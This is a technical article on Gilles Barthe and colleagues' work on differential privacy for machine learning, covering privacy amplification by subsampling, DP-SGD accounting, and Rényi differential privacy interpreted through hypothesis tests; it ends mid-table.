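# Gilles Barthe on privacy amplification and Rényi differential privacy for machine learning

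## Differential privacy as a divergence, and how it is used in training

Differential privacy defines mathematically what it means for a computation on personal data to reveal little about any one person. Gilles Barthe came to it from program verification, which proves properties of programs mathematically. He joined the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid in 2008 and is now also a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum. He lists differential privacy and machine learning on his home page among the applications of his recent work.

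Three papers by Barthe, Borja Balle, Marco Gaboardi and others bear on how engineers measure privacy when they train a model on personal data. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) works out how much privacy an algorithm gains when it runs on a random sample of the data. A paper at NeurIPS 2019 deals with noise added after a private step. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy* (Balle, Barthe and colleagues, 2019; published at AISTATS 2020) examines what a popular variant of differential privacy guarantees against an attacker who tries to guess whether a given person's data was included.

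Trained models can leak their training data. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) cites an attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system, and assumes a stronger attacker, who has the model's parameters, knows the training procedure and may even control the rest of the training data. Simple statistics can also leak private information. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who receives a regular count of staff in prenatal care and notices that it rose on the day a new employee started.

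### Neighbouring datasets and the definition

A mechanism is a randomized algorithm that takes a dataset and returns an output, such as a count, a table or the parameters of a neural network. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. Some authors mean that one dataset contains a record the other lacks (add/remove); others mean that the datasets have the same size and one record has a different value in each (substitute). The choice often matters little, because a substitution is a removal followed by an addition. Steinke shows that an (ε, δ) guarantee for add/remove therefore becomes at worst a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee for substitution. The choice matters much more when records are sampled at random.

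A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must hold with x and x′ in either order. The number ε limits the factor by which one person's record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small additional allowance. δ must be small because a mechanism that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, therefore repeats the standard advice to keep δ far below one divided by the number of contributors.

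Randomized response, an old survey technique, illustrates the definition with a single bit. Suppose a respondent has a secret yes or no, and she reports the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. The dataset is her one bit, and its only neighbour, by substitution, is the other bit. The report "yes" has probability 3/4 if her secret is yes and 1/4 if it is no, a ratio of 3. By symmetry, the report "no" gives the same ratio with the two secrets swapped. So the mechanism is (ε, 0)-differentially private with e^ε = 3, or ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

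The logarithm of that ratio is the privacy loss. For an output y it is

ln( Pr[M(x) = y] / Pr[M(x′) = y] ),

and it measures how strongly y speaks for x against x′. (The 2020 paper uses the same name for the ratio without the logarithm.) With x = yes and x′ = no, the report "yes" has a loss of +1.10 and the report "no" a loss of −1.10, since the latter points to the wrong answer. An attacker who began with even odds on the respondent's secret and saw "yes" would now hold odds of 3 to 1. Averaged over what a respondent with the secret "yes" actually reports, the loss is 3/4 · 1.10 − 1/4 · 1.10 ≈ 0.55, half of the worst case. That gap between the average and the worst case is small change for one answer, but in training it becomes the main thing to get right.

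### The same definition as a distance

The definition makes a demand about every set of outputs at once. A single number can carry the same content. For two probability distributions P and Q, the hockey-stick divergence is

H_ε(P‖Q) = the largest value, over all sets S, of P(S) − e^ε · Q(S).

The maximum is reached when S contains exactly the outputs y for which P(y) exceeds e^ε · Q(y). The divergence is therefore the sum of P(y) − e^ε · Q(y) over those outputs. The name comes from the graph of the function max(t − e^ε, 0), which is flat and then slopes upward. At ε = 0 the divergence is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event.

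Now let P be the distribution of M(x) and Q that of M(x′). The link to privacy takes two lines:

1. The privacy inequality for this pair, rearranged, reads P(S) − e^ε · Q(S) ≤ δ for every S.
2. All of these differences are at most δ exactly when the largest of them is, and the largest is H_ε(P‖Q).

So M is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when H_ε(M(x)‖M(x′)) ≤ δ for all neighbouring x and x′.

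For randomized response, as long as e^ε is below 3, the sum has one positive term and the divergence is 3/4 − e^ε/4. From ε = ln 3 on, the divergence is 0. The same coin-flipping survey is therefore (0, 1/2)-, (ln 2, 1/4)- and (ln 3, 0)-differentially private, where ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Each pair is a point on a curve that the 2018 paper calls the privacy profile.

The equivalence is nearly a restatement, and it was first used to check programs. *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning for Differential Privacy* (2012), by Barthe, Köpf and colleagues, presented CertiPriv, a framework in which the proof assistant Coq checks every step of a privacy proof. The paper expressed differential privacy through a symmetric version of the divergence, which takes the larger of the two directions, and used it to give the first machine-checked proofs that two standard tools, the Laplace and exponential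 mechanisms, are private.

A year later Barthe and Olmedo, in *Beyond Differential Privacy*, switched to the one-directional form above and observed that it belongs to the f-divergences, a family that statisticians have studied since the 1960s and that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then built a program logic on it. A statement in this logic gives an upper bound δ on the divergence between the results of two programs, or two runs of one program, that start from related memories, such as neighbouring datasets. The rules follow the program's structure. If the first half of a program has the bound (ε₁, δ₁) and the second half has (ε₂, δ₂), the rule for sequences gives the whole program (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). A verifier can therefore work through the code without listing the sets of outputs that the original definition quantifies over.

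The 2018 paper credits the characterization to Barthe and Olmedo and says that it uses it "for the first time in the context of algorithm analysis". Writing the privacy definition as a divergence lets the paper apply general facts about divergences. A mechanism that runs on a random sample has an output distribution that is a mixture, with one component for each possible sample. The original privacy inequality is hard to apply to mixtures because it bounds ratios of probabilities, and a mixture is a sum. The hockey-stick divergence is convex, so the divergence between two mixtures can be bounded using the divergences between their components.

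### One step of DP-SGD

Random sampling matters because DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, depends on it. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly taking a batch of examples, computing the gradient (the direction in which the error on those examples grows fastest) and moving the parameters a small distance the opposite way. The version of DP-SGD by Abadi and colleagues changes this update to limit how much any single example can affect it. One step works as follows.

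1. Each of the N records enters the batch independently with probability γ, a scheme known as Poisson subsampling. The expected batch size is L = γN.
2. The algorithm computes a gradient for each example separately and shortens any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C.
3. It sums these clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate and divides by L.
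4. It moves the parameters against this noisy average, by an amount that the learning rate sets.

Clipping is there because nobody knows in advance how large a gradient one odd example might produce. After clipping, adding or removing a record shifts the sum by at most C. The noise is in proportion to C as well, so σ alone determines how well the noise hides the shift. (Substituting a record can shift the sum by up to 2C, one of the places where the choice of neighbours has a price.)

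Practice has not always followed step 1. Abadi and colleagues shuffled the examples and cut them into batches for efficiency, although their analysis assumed independent sampling. More recent developers take the assumption seriously. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google Research's announcement of a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy, calls Poisson sampling "a central component of DP-SGD".

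### Why thousands of steps need an accountant

Each training step reads the data again and reveals a little more about it. If the survey respondent answers the same question ten times, flipping fresh coins each time, the worst-case losses add up to 10 · ln 3 ≈ 10.99, a probability ratio of 59,049. But an attacker sees that ratio only if all ten reports agree. For a respondent whose secret is "yes", the probability that all ten reports are "yes" is about 6 percent, and the average total loss is 5.49, half the worst-case total.

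With Gaussian noise the mismatch is more extreme, because the worst-case loss is infinite. Steinke's calculation shows that if the noise in step 3 has σ = 4, we ignore sampling, and one record shifts the sum by the full C, the privacy loss follows a normal distribution with mean 1/32 and standard deviation 1/4. The loss is nearly always small, but it has no upper limit. This is why DP-SGD needs a δ above zero, and why its total has to be calculated from the distribution of the loss.

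A privacy accountant is a program that keeps this total. A better accounting method can greatly improve the reported guarantee without any change to the training. For 10,000 steps with γ = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 9.34 from the strong composition theorem, until then the best general rule for adding up (ε, δ) guarantees. Their moments accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run. This lowers the limit on probability ratios from more than 11,000 to about 3.5. According to Steinke, strong composition gives a looser bound because it cuts off the tail of the privacy loss twice, once to give each step an ε and a δ, and again to combine the steps.

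The remedy is to carry a fuller description of the loss through all the steps and to cut off the tail once, at the end. The moments accountant did this internally. Mironov turned the quantity it tracked into a privacy definition of its own, based on the Rényi divergence. For an order α greater than 1, this is

R_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ_y Q(y) · (P(y)/Q(y))^α.

Equivalently, the divergence is 1/(α − 1) times the logarithm of the average, under P, of e raised to (α − 1) times the privacy loss. A higher order α gives more weight to rare but revealing outputs. The divergence approaches the average privacy loss as α falls towards 1, and the maximum as α grows without limit. For randomized response, these limits are 0.55 and 1.10, and the value at α = 2 is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

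A mechanism satisfies (α, ρ)-Rényi differential privacy (RDP) if R_α(M(x)‖M(x′)) ≤ ρ for all neighbouring x and x′. If one step has bound ρ₁ and the next has bound ρ₂ at the same order α, together they have bound ρ₁ + ρ₂. When the steps are independent, this holds because their privacy losses add, and the exponential turns that sum into a product. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, which the logarithm turns back into a sum. In DP-SGD, each step depends on the parameters that earlier steps produced, so Mironov's proof replaces the later factor with its worst case over all possible outputs of the earlier steps.

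Gaussian noise is especially easy to account for with Rényi divergence. If σ is the noise's standard deviation divided by the largest possible shift, one release has ρ = α/(2σ²) at order α, and T releases have Tρ. An accountant for DP-SGD therefore computes ρ for one step at a list of orders, multiplies by the number of steps, converts the total at each order into an ε for the chosen δ, and reports the smallest ε. The list can be short, since Mironov found that thirteen fixed orders did almost as well as the best possible order in an example that mixed three mechanisms over up to 100 rounds.

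This accounting leaves open exactly how much random batches help and how much of the final ε is an artefact of the conversion from RDP. If the run above had used the whole dataset in each of its 10,000 steps, with the same σ = 4, the RDP total would be 312.5 · α, which Mironov's rule converts to an ε of about 430. Random batches of one percent reduce that to 1.26, so nearly all of the stated privacy comes from the attacker not knowing who was in which batch. The conversion can also overstate ε. At δ = 1/4, the smallest valid ε for randomized response is 0.69, but the same rule, applied to its RDP bounds, gives at least 1.10 at every order.

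## How random sampling strengthens privacy: the 2018 paper

If a training step uses a random one percent of the records, then 99 times in 100 it reveals nothing about any given person, and an attacker cannot tell which times those are. Turning this into a bound is harder because the output follows a mixture over all possible batches. A neighbouring dataset produces a second mixture, with different weights and some different batches. The guarantee for the mechanism M that runs on each batch covers only pairs of neighbouring batches, not the two mixtures.

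Before 2018, researchers had analyzed one sampling method at a time. Li, Qardaji and Su (2011), in *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy*, approached the problem through k-anonymity, an older technique that makes every published record identical to at least k − 1 others. They proved that Poisson subsampling at rate γ multiplies both e^ε − 1 and δ by γ. An earlier lemma, from a blog post by the computer scientist Adam Smith, covered only ε = 1 and gave a new ε of 2γ. For ε = 1 and γ = 0.1, Smith's lemma gives 0.2 and the 2011 result gives 0.159.

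Balle and colleagues wanted one method for every kind of sampling, and a way to show when its bounds could not be improved. They also saw a use for sampling outside training. Apple's iOS and Google's Chrome collected data with privacy parameters fixed in the software, but someone who found those parameters too weak could still get stronger privacy by submitting only a random sample of the data.

### The privacy profile

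The method works with the whole privacy profile of M. In terms of the hockey-stick divergence, this curve is

δ_M(ε) = the largest value of H_ε(M(x)‖M(x′)) over all neighbouring x and x′.

For two common mechanisms the curve has an exact formula. The Laplace mechanism adds noise with exponential tails to a number. If r is the largest shift that one record can cause, divided by the scale of the noise, then

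δ(ε) = max(0, 1 − e^((ε − r)/2)).

This mechanism is usually described as (r, 0)-differentially private, which corresponds to the point where the curve reaches zero. For r = 1, the curve also contains the guarantees (0.5, 0.22) and (0, 0.39).

For Gaussian noise, let r be the largest shift divided by the standard deviation, and Φ(t) the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Balle and Yu-Xiang Wang showed in 2018 that

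δ(ε) = Φ(r/2 − ε/r) − e^ε · Φ(−r/2 − ε/r).

With r = 1, this gives δ = 0.38 at ε = 0, 0.13 at ε = 1 and 0.02 at ε = 2. δ keeps falling as ε grows but never reaches zero. Some profiles are constant. For example, a mechanism that publishes one random record out of n has δ = 1/n at every ε.

That last example comes from the journal version, Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2020), in *Privacy Profiles and Amplification by Subsampling*, which also relates the profile to Rényi divergence. For any two distributions P and Q,

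e^((α − 1)·R_α(P‖Q)) = 1 + α(α − 1) · ∫ [ e^((α − 1)ε) · H_ε(P‖Q) + e^(−αε) · H_ε(Q‖P) ] dε,

where the integral runs over all ε ≥ 0. For randomized response with truth probability 3/4 and α = 2, the right-hand side comes to 7/3, which agrees with the value ln(7/3) found earlier. So the hockey-stick divergences at all ε, in both directions, determine the Rényi divergences at all orders. For a whole mechanism the formula gives only an upper bound on the RDP parameter, because the worst pair of datasets may differ from one ε to the next.

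### Splitting the batches

Let ω be the distribution of the batch drawn from x, and ω′ that of the batch drawn from x′. A coupling is a joint distribution of two random variables that keeps the distribution of each. The maximal coupling makes the two batches identical as often as possible. With probability 1 − η it draws a single batch from the part that ω and ω′ share, and uses it for both. With probability η it draws the two batches from what is left of each distribution, and these leftovers have no batch in common. Here η is the total variation distance between ω and ω′. In symbols,

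ω = (1 − η)·ω₀ + η·ω₁ and ω′ = (1 − η)·ω₀ + η·ω₁′.

Running M on the batch preserves the split. The two output distributions are μ = (1 − η)·μ₀ + η·μ₁ and μ′ = (1 − η)·μ₀ + η·μ₁′, where μ₀, μ₁ and μ₁′ are the output distributions of M on batches from ω₀, ω₁ and ω₁′, respectively.

Ordinary convexity, applied at this point, compares the parts one by one:

H_ε(μ‖μ′) ≤ (1 − η)·H_ε(μ₀‖μ₀) + η·H_ε(μ₁‖μ₁′) = η·H_ε(μ₁‖μ₁′).

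This shrinks δ by the factor η but leaves ε unchanged, so it doesn't help a mechanism that already has δ = 0. The bound is loose because of how it treats the shared part, which contributes μ₀(z) − e^ε·μ₀(z) at each output z. That quantity is negative and could offset some of the difference between μ₁ and μ₁′, but ordinary convexity treats it as zero.

The central theorem of the 2018 paper, advanced joint convexity, keeps the negative term. Choose ε′ so that e^ε′ = 1 + η(e^ε − 1), and write β for e^ε′/e^ε. The algebra for a single output z takes three steps (omitting the z):

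1. Expand the difference: μ − e^ε′·μ′ = η·μ₁ − (e^ε′ − 1)(1 − η)·μ₀ − e^ε′·η·μ₁′.
2. Replace e^ε′ − 1 by η(e^ε − 1) and take out the factor η: η·[μ₁ − (e^ε − 1)(1 − η)·μ₀ − e^ε′·μ₁′].
3. Since (e^ε − 1)(1 − η) = e^ε − e^ε′, the bracket equals μ₁ − e^ε·[(1 − β)·μ₀ + β·μ₁′].

Adding up the positive values over all outputs gives

H_ε′(μ‖μ′) = η · H_ε(μ₁ ‖ (1 − β)·μ₀ + β·μ₁′).

This is an equality, so the derivation is exact up to this point. The new privacy parameter is ε′ = ln(1 + η(e^ε − 1)), which is smaller than ε whenever η is below 1 and ε is above 0.

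Convexity bounds the divergence on the right by a weighted average of H_ε(μ₁‖μ₀) and H_ε(μ₁‖μ₁′), each of which compares two mixtures over batches. Any coupling of the two batch distributions bounds such a divergence by an average over pairs of batches. A pair that is k changes apart contributes δ_k(ε), the profile of M for datasets that differ by k neighbouring steps (its group privacy), so the aim is to pair batches that are close together. Balle and colleagues call two batch distributions distance-compatible if some coupling pairs each batch from the first only with the nearest batches that the second can produce. When such a coupling exists, no other coupling gives a smaller bound.

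Steinke gives an example of why closeness matters. Suppose a sampling method takes the entire dataset with probability γ and otherwise takes nothing. Each record still has only a probability γ of being used, but privacy doesn't meaningfully improve, because an attacker may see at once that everybody's data was included. In terms of couplings, the shared batch is empty, and the full dataset is n changes away from it.

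Knowing the mechanism also helps when computing δ_k. A general rule derives δ_k from the ordinary profile, but for Laplace noise one can instead multiply the shift by k in the exact formula. With r = 1, two changes and ε = 1, the general rule gives δ = 0.59 and the exact formula gives 0.39.

### Bounds for the common sampling methods

The same two steps, with a different coupling each time, give the following bounds. In every row the new ε is ln(1 + η(e^ε − 1)).

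| Sampling method | Neighbouring datasets | η | New δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, rate γ | add/remove | γ | γ·δ(ε) |
| m of n records, without replacement | substitute | m/n | (m/n)·δ(ε) |
| m draws from n records, with replacement | substitute | 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m | sum of p_k·δ_k(ε) for k = 1 to m |
| m draws from n records, with replacement | add/remove for the dataset, substitute for the batch | 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m | sum of p_k·δ_k(ε) for k = 1 to m |

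Here p_k is the probability that exactly k of the m draws pick the record in which the datasets differ.

Poisson sampling is the simplest case. Suppose x contains Ann's record and x′ is the same dataset without it. The shared part ω₀ consists of batches drawn from everyone else, and ω₁ consists of the same batches with Ann added. Each pair of batches differs only in Ann's record, so this coupling pairs only neighbours, and the divergence between the outputs is at most δ(ε). Swapping x and x′ cancels more of the difference and gives a smaller bound.

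When batches have a fixed size, removing Ann would leave the batch one record short, so the coupling replaces her record with another. This is why the method is paired with substitution. Sampling with replacement can pick Ann several times, and each copy needs its own substitution, which is why there is a sum over k. For 8 draws from 100 records, η is 0.077, and the probability of picking her at least twice is about 0.003.

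Li and colleagues had already proved the Poisson bound. For sampling without replacement, the same bound follows from a proof in Jonathan Ullman's 2017 course notes, though the notes state a weaker result. Bun and colleagues had found the right rate of growth for sampling with replacement in 2015, and the 2018 paper supplied the best constants. The result in the last row was new. It suits cases where a graphics processor's memory fixes the batch size but the privacy guarantee concerns adding or removing a person. The guarantee then depends on n, the size of the dataset.

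In a later survey, Steinke gives a simpler proof of the bounds for Poisson and fixed-size sampling. It takes about a page and treats separately the cases where the differing record is in the batch and where it is not, without using divergences or maximal couplings. The stronger argument for the 2018 method is that it applies more widely, including to repeated draws and mixed neighbouring relations.

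### Poisson sampling under substitution

Poisson sampling under substitution is a problem for the method because no distance-compatible coupling exists. Suppose x contains Ann where x′ contains Bob, and both have n records. The shared batches, which contain neither person, have between 0 and n − 1 records, while the batches with Ann have between 1 and n. If we know only how private M is under substitution, we can compare batches only when they are the same size, because substitutions don't change a batch's size. So the empty batch can't be compared with any batch that contains Ann, and the batch of all n records can't be compared with any shared batch.

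Balle and colleagues therefore sort the batches by size and compare each size separately. Their bound is

δ′ = γβ·δ(ε) + γ(1 − β)·[ q₁·δ(ε₁) + … + q_(n−1)·δ(ε_(n−1)) + q_n ],

where q_k is the probability that a batch containing Ann has k records, and ε_k = ε + ln( (γ/(1 − γ))·(n/k − 1) ). The shift in ε corrects for the fact that a given size is not equally likely with and without Ann. At the typical size, k = γn, the correction is zero. For larger batches ε_k is below ε, so δ(ε_k) can be larger than δ(ε). The last term, q_n, is for the full batch. The formula has one term per possible batch size, and even a mechanism with δ = 0 gets a small positive δ.

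Both versions of the paper state that the method would fail here even if we knew the privacy of M under add/remove. This claim looks too strong. Replacing Ann by Bob in a batch takes two add/remove steps, and no batch with Bob and without Ann is closer. The coupling therefore meets the paper's definition, and the bound becomes γ·[(1 − β)·δ₁(ε) + β·δ₂(ε)]. It is easier to do the whole analysis under add/remove and convert the result to substitution at the end with Steinke's rule. For example, if a mechanism has ε = 1 and δ = 0 under add/remove, sampling at one percent gives ε′ = 0.017 under add/remove, and so at most 0.034 under substitution.

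### What one percent sampling buys

Take Poisson sampling with γ = 0.01 and a mechanism with δ = 10⁻⁵. The new δ is 10⁻⁷ whatever the value of ε. The gain in ε depends heavily on where it starts:

| ε on the batch | ε′ after sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 59-fold |
| 2 | 0.062 | 32-fold |
| 4 | 0.43 | 9-fold |
| 8 | 3.43 | 2.3-fold |

This is because sampling averages probability ratios, while ε is the logarithm of a ratio. At ε = 8, some output may be 2,981 times as likely when Ann is in the batch. She is in the batch 1% of the time, and otherwise the ratio is 1, so the average is about 30.8 and the new parameter ε′ is its logarithm, 3.43. The attacker's uncertainty about the batch can divide the ratio by at most 100, which subtracts at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 from ε. The proportional reduction therefore shrinks as ε grows. In the journal version, Balle and colleagues describe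 this as a phase transition, with ε′ close to ηε when ε is small and close to ε when ε is large. This makes sampling a poor substitute for adding enough noise at each step.

The same curve shows why it helps to draw a new batch for each step. If a mechanism with ε = 4 runs twice on separately drawn batches, sampling reduces ε to at most 0.43 for each run, or 0.86 in total. If both runs use the same secret batch, they count as one mechanism with ε = 8, and sampling reduces ε to at most 3.43.

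### How far the bound can be improved

Balle and colleagues showed that the formula is the best possible by constructing a mechanism that attains it. Their randomized membership mechanism checks whether a particular record, such as Ann's, is in its input, then uses randomized response to report the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise.

Let p = 3/4 and γ = 0.01. If Ann is not in the dataset, she is never in the batch, and the report is "yes" with probability 0.25. If she is in the dataset, that probability is 0.99 · 0.25 + 0.01 · 0.75 = 0.255. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.02. Without sampling the ratio is 3, so the formula also gives 1 + 0.01 · (3 − 1) = 1.02. The actual ratio and the formula agree at every ε and every p. The argument also holds for sampling without replacement, and for sampling with replacement, where extra copies of Ann make no difference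 because the mechanism only checks whether she is there. The first three rows of the table are therefore tight, and no better proof could remove the logarithm from the formula.

But this shows only that some mechanism attains the bound. Someone who knows that the mechanism adds Gaussian noise might be able to prove a tighter bound. Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024) made this distinction explicit in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification*. They call a bound mechanism-agnostic if it uses only the privacy parameters of M, and mechanism-specific if it also uses the form of the noise.

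Schuchardt and colleagues sort the possible batches more finely, for instance by how many of the changed records each contains. They then couple all the resulting groups at once, whereas the 2018 method couples two distributions at a time. Finally, they look for the worst batches consistent with the distances between them, and compare small mixtures of outputs without splitting the mixtures into single pairs. Splitting them by convexity gives the 2018 bounds, and Schuchardt and colleagues prove that they can recover any guarantee from the 2018 framework this way.

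For one person under Poisson sampling and add/remove, the specific bound for Gaussian noise is identical to the 2018 bound applied to the full Gaussian profile. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest that this is why nobody had noticed the gap between the specific and agnostic bounds. The gap appears when a batch can reveal different amounts, as in sampling with replacement, where a record can enter the batch more than once. The agnostic bound adds up the worst case for each count separately. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and 8 draws from 100 records, their bound on δ is more than ten times smaller than the 2018 bound once ε reaches 2, though they note that their bound is still not tight.

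The same effect occurs with groups of people, since a batch may contain any number of a group's members. With Laplace noise and a sampling rate of 0.2, the specific bounds are stronger than the agnostic ones for groups of two or more. The two kinds of bound are equal for randomized response, as expected, since that mechanism makes the agnostic bound tight.

The gain from analyzing a group jointly can matter in training, though the comparison here is with a cruder method that computes the guarantee for one person and extends it to the group by a general rule. Schuchardt and colleagues trained a small image classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a guarantee of ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for any two people together. Under the general rule, training had to stop after fewer than 200 steps, at 79.6 percent accuracy. With the joint analysis, training completed the planned eight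 passes through the data and reached 91.2 percent, with δ still below 10⁻⁷.

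## What Rényi differential privacy says about an attacker's test: the 2020 paper

An accountant for DP-SGD adds up Rényi bounds and converts the total to an ε only at the end. The Rényi bound itself is hard to interpret because it limits an average of powers of probability ratios. Ordinary differential privacy is easier to interpret, as a limit on how well an attacker can guess. In the 2020 paper, Balle and colleagues found that Rényi differential privacy has only a partial interpretation of this kind, and the tools they built to show this also gave a better way to compute ε.

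### False alarms and missed detections

Suppose an attacker knows the mechanism M and two neighbouring datasets, x without Ann's record and x′ with it. The attacker sees one output and has to say which dataset produced it. A test is a set S of outputs. If the output falls in S, the attacker says Ann is in the data.

Let P and Q be the distributions of M(x) and M(x′). The test raises a false alarm with probability f = P(S) when Ann is absent, and misses her with probability m = 1 − Q(S) when she is present. An attacker who ignores the output and says "Ann" 5 percent of the time has f = 0.05 and m = 0.95, and any such blind guess has f + m = 1.

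Applying the privacy inequality to S with the datasets swapped gives the first line below, and applying it to the outputs outside S gives the second:

1 − m ≤ e^ε · f + δ

1 − f ≤ e^ε · m + δ

Since S can be any set, these two lines contain the whole definition. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when the error rates of every test, on every pair of neighbouring datasets, satisfy both. The pairs (f, m) that do so form the privacy region. Su (2024), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*, credits the connection to Wasserman and Zhou in 2010 and its refinement to Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath. (The long version of the 2020 paper misprints the theorem, leaving out one factor e^ε.)

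For randomized response with ε = ln 3, an attacker who accepts a 5 percent false alarm rate detects Ann at most 15 percent of the time. An attacker whose two error rates are equal is wrong at least a quarter of the time. At ε = 8, the region excludes very little. An attacker with a 5 percent false alarm rate could detect Ann almost always, and the guarantee only matters against very cautious attackers. An attacker who accepts one false alarm in 10,000 detects her at most about 30 percent of the time.

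### Sorting the outputs into groups

A test sorts the outputs into two groups and records only each output's group. An attacker could keep more detail by using more groups. Balle and colleagues define the k-cut of a divergence as the largest value it can take after someone sorts the outputs of P and Q into k groups. The sorting may be random, but for the divergences considered here randomness never increases this value, because a random sorting is a mixture of fixed ones, and at least one of those gives a value at least as large.

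Merging outputs discards information, so it can't increase the divergence. The k-cuts therefore never decrease as k grows. A divergence is k-generated if k groups are always enough to reach its full value.

The hockey-stick divergence is 2-generated. A single set of outputs attains its full value, so sorting the outputs into that set and the rest preserves the divergence. Yes-or-no tests therefore capture (ε, δ)-differential privacy completely.

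Rényi divergence behaves differently. Take three outputs a, b and c, with probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 under P and 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 under Q. At order 2 the possible groupings give:

| Grouping | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|
| a, b and c separate | 0.308 |
| a alone, b with c | 0.260 |
| c alone, a with b | 0.208 |
| b alone, a with c | 0.011 |

The best test with two answers reaches a divergence of 0.260, which is less than the full divergence between P and Q. The probability ratios P/Q of the three outputs are 7/3, 7/6 and 7/12, and this test merges b with c, which replaces their two ratios with an average. Rényi divergence depends on the average taken after each ratio is raised to the power α. Because this power function is strictly convex for α above 1, averaging two different ratios first makes the result smaller.

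The same argument rules out every finite k. If k + 1 outputs have k + 1 different ratios, any sorting into k groups puts at least two of them together, which lowers the divergence. Rényi divergence therefore needs infinitely many groups in general. In the paper's terms, it is ∞-generated.

Balle and colleagues also show how to construct definitions that tests with k answers capture completely. They start with a quasi-convex function of the probabilities of k groups (one whose value at a mixture of two inputs is never more than the larger of its values at those inputs) and take its largest value over all ways of forming the groups. Total variation distance arises this way with k = 2. They also found a 2-generated divergence for Gaussian differential privacy, a definition by Dong, Roth and Su that compares the attacker's task with telling apart two shifted normal distributions.

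The paper suggests that the number of groups may indicate how complex a verification tool for a given privacy definition has to be, but it does not settle the question. In *Approximate Span Liftings* (2019), Sato, Barthe and colleagues had already built a program logic for proving Rényi differential privacy and two related definitions. This logic extends earlier ones for (ε, δ)-differential privacy to a wider class of divergences and to continuous distributions.

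### What a Rényi bound says about tests

A Rényi bound still limits every test. Sorting outputs into two groups can't increase the divergence, so a mechanism with (α, ρ)-RDP has error rates that satisfy

f^α · (1 − m)^(1 − α) + (1 − f)^α · m^(1 − α) ≤ e^((α − 1)ρ),

and the same inequality with f and m exchanged. These pairs form the privacy region of RDP at order α. For randomized response with truth probability 3/4, ρ is 0.85 at order 2. With 5 percent false alarms, this bound alone allows the attacker to detect Ann 30 percent of the time, twice the true limit.

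Conversely, if every test stays inside the region for ρ, the 2-cut is at most ρ, but the full divergence may be larger. A mechanism with the output distributions from the table would pass every yes-or-no test for ρ = 0.26 at order 2, in both directions, and still violate (2, 0.26)-RDP.

Balle and colleagues describe this as a semantic separation between standard differential privacy and its Rényi variants. It is easy to read too much into that. For a given pair of distributions, one can draw the trade-off curve, which shows the smallest possible m for each f. This curve does determine the Rényi divergence, through a formula that Su gives for curves without jumps:

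R_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln ∫ |slope at f|^(1 − α) df, with f running from 0 to 1.

In the example with three outputs, the curve has three straight pieces of equal width, with slopes −12/7, −6/7 and −3/7. The average of one over the steepness is 49/36, and its logarithm is 0.308, the full divergence. So the tests together contain the missing information, but checking each one separately against the region for ρ loses it.

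Su goes further and argues that hypothesis testing is the right way to describe every version of differential privacy. If a definition compares two output distributions and processing the output can't weaken its guarantee, then it depends on those distributions only through their trade-off curve. I find no conflict with the 2020 result, which concerns a limit on one test at a time.

Rényi bounds can mislead about which of two mechanisms is easier to attack. Su cites a comparison between Gaussian noise and randomized response, which can be illustrated with ε = 1. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means one apart have a larger Rényi divergence, at every order above 1, than the two output distributions of randomized response with ε = 1. Yet an attacker with even prior odds guesses right 69 percent of the time against the Gaussian noise and 73 percent of the time against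 randomized response. Because randomized response also satisfies the Gaussian mechanism's Rényi bounds, those bounds alone can't rule out an attacker who is right 73 percent of the time.

### Fitting a line to the region

The privacy regions make converting RDP to (ε, δ) a geometry problem. Balle and colleagues show that a conversion is valid for all mechanisms exactly when the RDP region fits inside the (ε, δ) region. Straight lines bound the (ε, δ) region, so for a given δ, the task is to find the lowest line that stays above the edge of the RDP region.

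1. Drop the first term of the RDP inequality, which is never negative. What remains rearranges to 1 − f ≤ (e^ρ · m)^((α − 1)/α).
2. Plot the right-hand side against m. The curve rises from zero and bends downwards, so every tangent lies above it.
3. A tangent that touches the curve at height h meets the vertical axis at h/α. To meet it at δ, the line must touch the curve at height αδ.
4. The slope at that point is ((α − 1)/α) · e^ρ · (αδ)^(−1/(α − 1)). Setting it equal to e^ε gives the new rule.

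The rule is

ε = ρ + ln((α − 1)/α) − (ln δ + ln α)/(α − 1).

Mironov's older rule, ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), comes from the same curve. His proof bounds the curve by δ when m is small and by e^ε · m when m is larger. It then uses the sum of the two bounds everywhere, which gives a line that never touches the curve.

The new rule lowers ε by ln(α/(α − 1)) + (ln α)/(α − 1), which depends only on the order α. The reduction is 1.39 at order 2, 0.36 at order 10 and 0.06 at order 100, so it matters most when the best order is low, which happens when the total privacy loss is large.

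For one release with Gaussian noise, where the noise's standard deviation and the largest shift are both 1, ρ = α/2. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the results are:

| Method | ε | Best order |
|---|---|---|
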